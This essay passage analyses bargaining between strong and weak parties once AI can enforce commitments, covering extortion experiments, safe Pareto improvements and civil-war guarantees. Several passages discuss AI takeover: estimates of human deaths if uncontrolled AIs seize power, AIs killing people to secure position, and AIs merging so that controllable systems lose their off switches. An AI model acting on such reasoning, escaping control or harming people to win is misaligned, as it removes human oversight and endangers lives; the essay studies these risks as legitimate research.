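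This argument applies to trade between groups that already own something, and a party that could take everything has no need to buy, even at a low price. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this objection in its *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI building a shell around the Sun to collect its energy would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Whether he spends the money depends far more on whether he wants what it buys than on how rich he is.

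A common reply is that the strong gain from trading with the weak even if the strong are better at everything. This is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both products faster, and without trade it needs 26 hours of labour while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns, Sylvania makes extra hot dogs and they trade, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

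But the calculation assumes that Sylvania survives and keeps its land. Suppose a farmer sells 10 units of work a year to a neighbour who could grow 100 units on the farmer's plot. The neighbour gains more from trading with the farmer than from ignoring him, but gains even more from taking the plot. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully and let the inhabitants keep their land, but that was not always the more profitable choice.

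Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, accepts that a stronger party must want something before it will give anything up for it, but thinks a very slight wish might be enough. He considers an extreme case of inequality, in which AI systems that no human controls have taken effectively all power. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. He guesses an 85% chance that they would care at least that much, and about a 70% chance that they would care and that this would stop their industry from killing most people.

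Greenblatt calls the notes "low-effort" and the topic very speculative, so the percentages deserve little confidence. His account of how slight goodwill could fail is more useful. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be competing for resources, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might mildly prefer to keep people alive but never get around to it, as large organisations often neglect their smallest priorities. Slight goodwill would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people might help the AI win. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die if such a takeover happens.

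If competing AIs would each spare people as long as the others did too, they could all sign a binding contract to do so, and none would fall behind. A party that feels generous today could also bind itself before the feeling fades or a less generous successor takes over. Both cases require somebody who already wants the weaker party to survive, because a binding commitment doesn't create that motive.

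The wish to see the weak party treated well can come from a third party, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of digital beings whose welfare most people ignore. If treating them well costs little, a minority that cares could pay everyone else to do it. A small country with one powerful friend might benefit in the same way. The friend needs something to pay with, so this works less well when power is concentrated. If five people control everything, there may be none among them who cares about the small country.

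### What the weak can offer by promising not to rebel

If suppressing a weaker party is expensive, that party can offer peace in exchange for better terms. A ruler who could rely on his subjects never to revolt would need fewer soldiers and informers, and he might share some of the savings with them. If AI can make a stronger party's promise to share binding, it can presumably do the same for a weaker party's promise to keep the peace.

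Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply a version of this reasoning to people and AI systems. In their models, current law leaves the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, although the conflict would be very damaging. They propose giving AI systems some of the private-law rights companies have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. The two sides could then trade on terms a court would enforce, giving each a reason to leave the other alone.

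However, the cost of conflict doesn't guarantee the weaker side a share. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* connects the hope that AI systems will compromise with people to a common view among social scientists that war is costly. That is a good reason to expect peace, but there may be peace only because the weaker side surrenders. If the weaker party in the ten-year example had a 5% chance of winning from the start, it would gain 50 units on average by fighting and lose 100, so it would submit. The stronger party would then take all 1,000 units without a deal, because it has no reason to offer a share in return for a promise not to fight when the weaker party wouldn't fight anyway.

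A binding promise never to rearm is worth something to the stronger party if the weaker party might recover. Suppose the weaker party would secretly rearm unless the stronger party spent 20 units a year on guards. Ten years of guarding would leave the stronger party with 800 of its 1,000 units. A war to destroy the weaker party's army at the start would leave it with 850, so it would prefer war. With the promise, it would need neither guards nor war and would keep all 1,000 units, so it should be willing to offer up to 150 units for the promise.

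However, AI can also make guarding cheaper, which removes most of the value of the weaker party's best offer. If cameras and automated patrols cut the cost of guarding to 2 units a year, guarding leaves the stronger party with 980, so the promise is worth at most 20.

Today's autocrats govern less effectively because of what they do to keep power. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators try to survive. Dictators put loyalists in jobs that require competence, and they restrict the media even though this makes the bureaucracy work less well. A ruler might give up some power to escape these losses. But if he could staff his ministries with AI systems that were both loyal and competent, he could avoid many of these losses without giving up any power.

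Being hard to suppress does not always make a weaker party safer. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back against an AI takeover unless the AI systems disempower them almost at once, and so expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. A population that will otherwise resist can offer a valuable promise not to, but it also gives the stronger party a reason to strike first and leave nobody to resist. Greenblatt thinks an AI that did not feel secure might kill people to protect its position, or might spare them because it needed human allies for a while.

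A weaker party that has to disarm to make its promise believable also loses its means of responding if the stronger party stops paying. The stronger party's commitment therefore has to be binding before the weaker party disarms.

### One law for the strong and the weak

Weaker parties might not need a special bargain if the strong need rules for dealing with one another and those rules also cover everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), using the example of choosing a foreign country to retire to. A retired person has few skills to offer and doesn't much mind what the locals value, as long as they obey the law and don't steal. Hanson thought people should view a world of vastly more capable robots in the same way. If the robots kept the peace among themselves using the same laws that protected human property, people could live comfortably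 on a tiny part of the world's wealth.

Hanson writes in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings could keep many of a person's descendants alive among much richer neighbours, as long as property rights stayed secure. At 5% interest, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he also suggests that older generations could pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than proving that future AI systems will have the right values. A commenter there objects that property is only a convention. If so, retirees depend on the strong continuing to observe it.

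The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* offers a reason for the strong to keep treating the weak well that doesn't rely on kindness. In a large group where no member is stronger than all the rest combined, everybody can commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack. Somebody who wants to rob a minority then has to recruit most of the group in secret, and anyone he approaches can report him. Potential recruits also have a reason to refuse, because a majority that has robbed one minority will find it easier to rob another, and many of those who joined the first robbery could be among the next victims. Many powerless people can live safely under this arrangement because the powerful members deter one another.

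The essay describes two ways the arrangement can fail. First, one member may become stronger than all the others combined and so need no recruits. Second, there may be an obvious line between the strong and the weak. The strong can then guess where their peers will stand without conspiring, and they can rob everyone on the other side without fearing that they will be next, since no other line is as clear. The essay recommends a wide variety of robots and human–robot mixtures to blur the boundary, and warns against separate laws for each group. Among states, having the most advanced AI might become such a line.

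Wei Dai, who writes on AI and decision theory, replied to Hanson in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He expects AI systems to be able to merge in the way described earlier. Merged agents don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the laws that protect people. Trying to preserve today's legal institutions into an age of powerful AI would then do little good.

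Dai adds that merging could make it harder to keep AI systems under human control. An AI that lets people shut it down or alter it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging gives AI systems a large advantage, the controllable ones will fall behind, and their owners will be under pressure to remove the controls. A weaker party that relied on an off switch could then lose it.

The reply assumes that agents can merge easily, which is doubtful for current AI systems. But even partial merging could do much to weaken Hanson's hope, which relies on many independent parties being wary of one another. If thousands of powerful agents merged into three, those three would still want rules among themselves, but they could agree far more easily on whose property to take. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* makes the same point about three agents that together hold half of all power.

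### Pacts among the strong

The strong can turn on everybody else without merging, as long as they trust one another. AI enforcement would help them build that trust.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, found that under majority rule, ruling groups of three can hold together while groups of two generally can't. Suppose leaders A, B and C have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any group with more than half of the total strength can expel the others, and those who remain divide 12 units in proportion to their strength. A and B could expel C and raise their shares from 3 and 4 units to about 5.1 and 6.9. But once C was gone, B could expel A and keep everything. A foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three leaders stay.

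The commitment problem protects members of a ruling group from expulsion. Nobody can promise that the first expulsion will be the last, so a leader who helps with it risks being expelled later. In their work on juntas, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use this reasoning against the economist Gordon Tullock's conjecture that juntas tend to collapse into one-person rule. They find that fairly large juntas can last if their members look far enough ahead.

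A perfect enforcer would remove this protection. If the leaders with strengths 3 and 4 could bind themselves never to turn on each other, they could expel the third leader and keep their gains safely.

All three leaders could instead sign a binding agreement to stay together, but two of them would get less from it than from the smaller pact. The political scientist William Riker argued that in competitive settings winning coalitions tend to be no larger than necessary, because every extra member takes a share. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026) notes that larger coalitions can form when there is more at stake than dividing a fixed prize, for instance when members want to spread risk or look legitimate. Even then they may not form. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models parties that build up binding agreements step by step. For one set of payoffs, it found only equilibria in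 which coalitions kept changing, and it could not establish whether another existed in which everyone ended up in a single agreement. The payoffs alone may therefore not determine whether a deal includes everyone.

Moorhouse's insurance deal is a pact between two strong parties. He argues that such deals improve the prospects of everyone who signs and leave nobody else worse off. That seems right in his model, where a third country gets nothing whether one power wins or two share. But the model leaves out the years before the contest is decided. While two great powers fear each other, each has a reason to court small countries and to keep its own soldiers and taxpayers content. Once they have divided the future in a binding treaty, they have less reason to do either. *Freeing Thucydides* raised the same danger about a joint enforcer.

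In Moorhouse's favour, a world with two powers is probably better for ordinary people than a world with one. People could compare the two systems and perhaps move to the better one. That would limit what each ruler can do to his subjects, unless the rulers also make a binding promise to return each other's emigrants.

### Whether the device arrives before the advantage

Most of the reasons for the strong to be generous weaken as their lead grows. They need less insurance, they gain nothing from a promise not to rebel once rebellion is impossible, and shared law stops protecting anyone when one party can overpower all the others. Goodwill is the only reason that can remain after a complete victory, and the weaker party then depends on what the stronger one happens to want.

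A device therefore has to be working, not just agreed on, before the stronger party's advantage is decisive. This is awkward because the deals are most valuable early, before the tools are at their most reliable. Moorhouse accepts that great powers that sign early will have to rely on largely untested methods of monitoring and enforcement. He is more hopeful than not that such a deal could work, but thinks the most promising methods may seem too strange to the leaders who have to approve them.

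Moorhouse also considers how rivals could keep either side from winning decisively while they build the tools. They could agree to grow in step, so that a single breach wouldn't give either a decisive lead and each could retaliate against small breaches. They might even deliberately leave themselves open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting their defences against nuclear weapons, which made a first strike less attractive. Rivals in AI could similarly each keep a way to disable the other's systems. Or they could develop the most advanced AI jointly, a proposal he takes from Goldstein and Salib. The main danger is that one side could build the decisive technology in secret. These are also arrangements between near-equals, and a party that is already far behind can't make a leader slow down. It would need other strong states to do that for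 their own reasons.

Signing a treaty early does not solve the problem if enforcement starts late. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of Moorhouse's paper, objects that many powerful parties in history have broken deals they made when they were weaker.

A party that expects to fall behind may therefore do better to bargain for an earlier or more reliable device than for a larger share. Suppose that in Moorhouse's example, at even odds, one side can choose between two deals. The first offers 5,000 units and a 50% chance that the device will be ready in time. The second offers 1,000 units and a 90% chance. If the device is late, the two sides return to the contest. With logarithmic value, the first deal is worth a sure 707 units and the second a sure 794, so that side should take the smaller share.

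## Using the power to commit against the weaker side

A stronger party can use a commitment device to bind itself to a harsh demand as well as to a generous promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can improve its terms by giving up some of its own options. In one of his examples, a buyer willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he can truthfully say that $16,000 is his limit, and a seller with no better offer has to take it.

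### Binding oneself first

The same move works in the earlier example, where the two parties divide 100 units. Without a deal, the stronger party gets 70, the weaker party gets 5 and the other 25 are wasted. Suppose the stronger party binds itself to a single offer of 6. The weaker party accepts because it would otherwise get 5, and the stronger party keeps 94. If the weaker party instead binds itself first to refuse anything below 29, the stronger party accepts 71 because it would otherwise get 70. Each party therefore gets 23 more units when it commits first than when the other party does.

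Either party can use commitment to capture the surplus, but only the stronger one can also use it to take what the other already had. As in the earlier example, the stronger party can bind itself to burn the hill farms unless the weaker party lets it have, say, 99 units.

The stronger party is more likely to commit first, for several reasons. It will probably own better AI systems for binding its future governments, and it may be able to find and destroy a device that the weaker party is building. It also loses proportionally less from a deadlock. If talks fail when the parties could have split the gains equally, the stronger party gets 70 instead of 82.5, a loss of 15%. The weaker party gets 5 instead of 17.5, a loss of more than 70%, so it has more reason to avoid risking a deadlock.

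The weaker party may have one advantage in committing first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, points out that going first depends on whether the other side learns of a commitment before making its own, and has little to do with clock time. A weaker party whose AI systems are easy to inspect can make its commitments known, while the stronger party's systems may be too advanced for others to read. The gap in expertise that stops the weaker party from checking promises could therefore help it commit first. But the stronger party can avoid this problem by committing through a simple mechanism, such as explosives wired to a timer. The stronger party will probably go first in most cases, unless it hasn't yet noticed that the weaker party is worth bargaining with.

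### Hard offers and threats

An offer of 6 is a hard bargain, and most people would call the demand for 99 a threat. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a proposal is a threat if its target would prefer that the other party had never been involved. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he hands them over, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. By this test, the demand for 99 is a threat, but the offer of 6 is not, because the weaker party would have had only 5 on its own.

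The test is harder to apply when the parties disagree about the baseline. Suppose the farms yield 5 units only because they get water from a reservoir the stronger party built upstream forty years ago. Without that water, they would yield 2. The stronger party now says it will close the sluices unless the weaker party accepts a share of 3. It can argue that it is charging for a service and that the weaker party will still be better off than if the reservoir had never existed. The weaker party can reply that it planned its farms around the water and that the 5 units are its own. Taken literally, the test supports the stronger party.

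The same test can classify almost any deal as a threat if the history is different. Suppose the stronger party seized the best land in the valley a century ago, and the weaker party might have had 20 units without the stronger party's involvement. Even an equal split of the surplus, which gives the weaker party 17.5, would then count as a threat. Somebody has to choose the date from which to count the other side's involvement, and each party will want the date that favours it.

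The test can also classify self-defence as a threat. In the ten-year example, the weaker party might bind itself to fight in year two unless the stronger party pays it. The stronger party would prefer that the weaker one had never been involved, since it would then have all 1,000 units. Most people would still defend the weaker party's right to resist, because they assume it is entitled to some of what it is defending. An AI enforcer would therefore need to know who owns what before it could identify threats, but the two parties may be fighting because they disagree about ownership.

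### When both sides bind themselves

Schelling's buyer wins because the seller has made no commitment. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who both try to commit without knowing whether their commitments will hold. If both commitments hold and the demands add up to more than there is to divide, the bargaining fails. Rational parties may still take this risk because each hopes that only its own commitment will hold.

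A simplified version uses the surplus of 25 units. Each party can try to bind itself to claiming all of it, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one attempt succeeds, that party takes the 25. If neither succeeds, they split the surplus equally, and if both succeed, they lose it. As long as q is above zero and below one, a party gains on average by trying, whatever the other side does. Both therefore try, and the negotiation fails with probability q². When q is 50%, a quarter of negotiations fail and each party gains 9.4 units on average, compared with 12.5 if neither had tried. When q is 90%, 81% fail and the average gain is only 2.4.

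More reliable commitment devices can therefore make bargaining worse, but they also make a better outcome possible. Once attempts to commit hold at least half the time, both parties can stably bind themselves to an equal split, because a party that claims more is too likely to be blocked by the other's commitment. With very reliable devices, the parties might lose almost the whole surplus or none of it, depending on what each expects the other to demand.

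Kokotajlo's essay is about the pressure to commit before thinking carefully. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. When such an agent learns of another's commitment, it gives in if it expects that to turn out better than resisting. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have done. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

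This can happen even when neither party is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullies severely. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They meet years later and end up in an all-out war.

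Such a war could start over a tiny disagreement. Suppose in the 100-unit example the stronger party values every unit equally, while the weaker party has logarithmic values. Measured from the no-deal payoffs, the Nash solution gives the weaker party about 14.5 units and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 14.8. If the stronger party has bound itself to the Nash solution and the weaker party to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they could fight over a third of a unit, even though both sincerely want a fair deal.

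One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they may have to commit before they are wise enough, since waiting lets somebody else go first. Another objection is that damaging fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI system could commit itself to lifelong revenge by changing its code, that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and that concern for reputation may not restrain an agent when one threat could be devastating.

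He said he held his claims weakly and was not certain the problem was a big one. Other writers have since found it hard to dismiss. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) initially argued that an agent could avoid modelling the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to a narrower claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster. More intelligence doesn't help much if there is no single rational demand to find. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different assumptions and so make incompatible demands.

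### Extortion in repeated dealings

A party can extort without announcing a threat. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player claim a fixed, larger share of the gains from cooperation. The extortioner sometimes defects, but it cooperates often enough that its opponent does best by always cooperating.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested such strategies on people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. Players got 30 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 cents and the other player got nothing. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists these payoffs in a later analysis of the same data.

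Their most extortionate program defected in the first round. After both players cooperated, it cooperated again 69% of the time. After it defected and the other player cooperated, it cooperated 54% of the time. It never cooperated after the other player defected. Against this program, a person who always cooperates earns about 19 cents a round, and the program earns about 37. The person gains 9 cents over mutual defection while the program gains 27, but the person would earn less by refusing to cooperate.

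Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two of them extortionate and two generous. The generous programs cooperated readily and were not designed to earn more than their opponents. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer. In theory, all four programs gave the students a reason to cooperate every time.

Both extortionate programs beat the students who played against them, but they earned less than the generous programs. The strongly and mildly extortionate programs averaged 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, while the mildly and strongly generous ones averaged 23.5 and 23.7. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those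 facing a generous program.

Refusing cost the students money too. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10% less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. This is encouraging for weaker parties whose cooperation the stronger party needs, because they can make extortion unprofitable if they are willing to accept some loss themselves.

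The result depends on the conditions, however. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strongest programs. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether the students knew they were playing against a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew this and played 500 rounds. On a scale where mutual cooperation earns 3, the extortionate program then averaged 2.94 and the generous one 2.26. Half the extortionate programs earned more than 3, and students cooperated about equally often with both types.

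Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine, and that they need time to learn which response earns them the most. If a government openly bound an AI system to a harsh policy, the weaker side would know it faced a machine, and the fixed policy would give it time to learn. The commitment would also keep the system from changing its strategy. This matters because, as Hilbe and colleagues explain, extortioners succeed in theory only if they stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents do.

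Unequal power makes extortion more tempting. In the main treatment reported in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), only one player in each group could replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 behaved as extortioners. They earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extortioners' partners earned only 16.1 cents, although they cooperated at least as often as the partners of players who behaved fairly. A weaker party has little to gain from withholding cooperation if the stronger one can easily replace it.

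People without such an advantage often fail when they try to extort. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that subjects tried extortion but succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Cooperation broke down in the other games. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found in an experiment that extortioners earned less than generous players until the researchers added a €10 bonus for outcompeting a partner. Rival governments may similarly value being ahead, even if both end up poorer.

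Governments might also choose their AI negotiators for this behaviour. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elected representatives to negotiate over contributions to a common goal. Voters tended to favour representatives whose own group paid less and who got other groups to make up the shortfall. The citizens of a stronger state might similarly prefer an AI agent that bullies the weaker side, even if they have no wish to bully anyone themselves.

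### Threats that are carried out

When a threat works, the victim loses resources but the threatened harm doesn't happen. The greater danger is that the threatener has to carry out the threat, either because the victim refuses or because both sides have bound themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in their Forethought essay that even a small risk of this could remove much of the expected value of a future in which groups with different values bargain.

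They give several reasons. Many moral views give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones, and some terrible things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything that would compensate for them. Suppose that a unit of resources used for harm does ten times as much bad as a unit used well does good. If 9 of every 100 units went into carrying out threats, the harm would cancel 90 of the 91 units of good produced by the rest. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values might be less willing to make threats and so lose most of their resources to people who make them.

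MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied the subject in depth. Little public writing exists on it, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas will make threats more likely. Their argument shows that threats could matter enormously if they became common and sometimes failed, but not how likely that is.

Leskelä sees reason for optimism in the fact that many ways of proving an intention need the other side's help, either to inspect the agent or to help build an arbitrator. A party that expects to benefit from a promise will gladly help, but the target of a threat can refuse, and the threatener may then struggle to show that it is serious. She observes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. The kidnapper could still privately resolve to kill them, but that would be unwise if nobody was paying attention to the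 threat.

She makes an exception for crude automatic devices. These can handle only simple terms, but simple terms are enough for a threat, since destroying something takes much less precision than delivering a share of the harvest every year. The first reliable commitment devices might therefore be more useful to extortionists than to parties that want to cooperate.

A threat also needs less credibility than many promises do. If the weaker party thinks the stronger one is only 20% likely to burn its farms, refusing a demand leaves it with 4 units on average instead of 5, so it would accept any share above 4. By contrast, the weaker party in the ten-year example needed two-in-three confidence in the enforcer before it would accept a promise of 300 units. A stronger party could make a series of doubtful threats and collect a little each time.

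Refusing to look may not be practical for a weaker party. If it has agreed to inspect the stronger party's AI agents to verify a treaty, it may find the threat while looking for something else. A powerful neighbour that has burned farms before doesn't need an inspection to prove that it would do so again. Leskelä's argument works best between parties that can walk away without serious harm and have no history of violence.

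### An enforcer that refuses to back extortion

If several parties share an arbitrator or an enforcer, they could forbid it to help with extortion. Leskelä suggests building minimal rules against aggression into such a system. She thinks these rules would benefit participants on average, because extortion destroys value. An arbitrator could decline to certify threats, and an enforcer could refuse to uphold agreements signed under duress, as human courts do.

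This rule would protect the weaker party's 5 units but give it no claim to the surplus, just like an enforcer that refuses to uphold any deal that leaves a party worse off than having no deal. Whoever writes the rule also has to distinguish threats from hard offers, which means settling the arguments over reservoirs, old conquests and self-defence in advance. A ban on every promise to retaliate could remove the weaker party's means of deterrence and leave it more exposed to an armed neighbour.

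Cancelling agreements made under duress also has a drawback. If a victim can't make a binding promise to pay over ten years, it can't offer one to save its farms, and the extortioner may demand everything at once. Cancellation could still discourage threats against parties with little to hand over immediately.

The greatest weakness is that the stronger party can still build its own device. Preventing this would require a heavily armed joint enforcer that could detect private devices and remove them by force. The stronger party would also have to accept a rule that limits it to 95 units when it might otherwise get 99. It has more reason to agree if it fears threats from other powers, though those powers could write a rule that protected only themselves, like the pacts among the strong discussed earlier. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all parties would accept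 a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable.

### Making a clash less destructive

Another approach is to reduce the damage if parties make incompatible demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change to the bargaining a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every party at least as well off as without the change, however the bargaining would have gone. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

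Their example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with an army or without one. If both have armies, the payoffs are:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

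If neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same except that a clash of demands is harmless and gives each country 1. But a country with an army can invade one that has none, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. Each country therefore does better with an army, whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one.

In the improved version, both parliaments tell their commissions not to raise an army. They also tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, perhaps by tying the commissioners' pay to the figures in the table. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one.

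The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have demanded it with armies. But when both demand it, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, both demand it one time in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Whatever the pattern of demands, the countries do at least as well as before.

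This reasoning assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions undemanding. The need for mutual commitment is a greater practical difficulty between unequal parties. A country that sends its leader without an army gets −5 if the other has secretly kept one, and the weaker party is usually less able to check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. These would help a weaker party only if it could still respond after discovering a breach.

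In a related idea, the weaker party could protect the hill farms by giving its AI negotiator a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the party itself doesn't value. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. The party might train the negotiator to mind losing an empty warehouse as much as losing the farms. If the warehouse is no harder to destroy, the stronger party can threaten the warehouse instead and expect the same concessions. If the negotiator refuses and the stronger party carries out that threat, the farms survive.

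Safe Pareto improvements can save a weaker party from destruction without protecting it from exploitation. The weaker party would still give in as often as before, and on the same terms. If the threat would have left it with 1 unit, it still gets 1. A stronger party might accept these improvements because they are designed not to change who would have won.

They may also encourage larger demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that renegotiate when their original demands would lead to an inefficient outcome. Suppose the stronger party demands 90 of the 100 units and the weaker party demands 20. Without renegotiation, they get 70 and 5. A renegotiation rule could instead give each side what the other's demand leaves over, so the stronger party gets 80 and the weaker party gets 10. Both are better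 off, even if they waste the remaining 10 units.

But if both parties know about this rule beforehand, neither loses anything by asking for too much. The stronger party might as well demand 95 and the weaker party 30. The rule then gives them 70 and 5, which is what they would have had with no deal. The improvement is safe only if the parties make the same demands they would have made without the rule, so they need some way to stop the rule from changing those demands.

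The newest work looks for improvements in a wider range of situations. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the parties play a harmless substitute game and then carry out the actions and payments they have attached to its result. In a version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. The drivers could instead write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, after agreeing that each result will give them more than the same choices would on the road. If both write "dare", each loses only 2. If one writes "dare" and the other writes "swerve", the first still gets 5 and the second gets 3 instead of 1.

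They tested several methods on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made improvements substantially more common and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because players could shift the gains from one to the other. Two parties that can't agree on how to divide the 100 units may then have to bargain over which safe improvement to adopt, and the stronger party could bind itself to the one it likes best.

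## What outside enforcement has done for weaker parties

No AI system has yet enforced a treaty between rival powers, but foreign troops, parliaments and magistrates have long enforced agreements between unequal parties. There is some evidence that rebels are safer when an outside power guarantees their settlement, which suggests that enforcement mainly protects the weak. But there is also some evidence that workers do worse when courts can jail them for breaking a contract, which suggests that it mainly serves the strong.

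### Guarantees for rebels who disarm

A government and rebels who make peace have to end up with one army between them, whereas two states can each keep their own. A side that has given up its forces can neither enforce the terms nor survive an attack. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this is why only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. The problem is the same as in the ten-year example, except that the treaty itself causes the shift in power.

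An outside power can help by promising to protect both sides while they disarm. Walter examined 41 civil wars. Outsiders made such a promise in six, and all six ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. Only two of the other 35 did. A fairer comparison uses only the 17 wars that reached formal talks, since most of the 35 never did. Talks succeeded in all six wars with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one.

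The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the explanation fairly well. Neither war was fought mainly by organised armies loyal to the two sides, so there was little to disband. Once the leaders had agreed, they could buy the support of the generals in Colombia and the tribes in Yemen.

In the talks that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, the rebel Patriotic Front signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops there during the transition. Its leader, Robert Mugabe, had said he would rather control the army, even with no seats in parliament, than have a parliamentary majority while his opponents controlled the army. The white minority, which was about to lose power, wanted protection too. It kept the air force, a fifth of the seats in the lower house and the right to British citizenship, which gave its members somewhere to go if the deal failed.

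When the Ibo were trying to secede from Nigeria, the government offered them an amnesty, a fair share of federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas. No outsider guaranteed these terms. The Ibo feared a massacre and refused to sign.

According to Walter, even a disarmament plan that was 95% safe would often be too risky for those disarming. Suppose a rebel group expects 20 units from fighting on and 40 from a settlement that the government honours. If betrayal would leave the group with nothing, it should disarm once it thinks the settlement has a 50% chance of holding. If it counts betrayal as a loss of 360 units, because the government might kill its supporters, it needs to be 95% confident. The weaker party in the ten-year example needed only two-in-three confidence because the worst it faced was losing its share.

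Six guarantees are a small sample, and Walter's coding makes the result look stronger than it is. She counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, so a similar force that failed would not have counted. This affects two of the six cases, the American intervention in Lebanon in 1958 and the Syrian one in 1976, and leaving them out makes the record four out of four.

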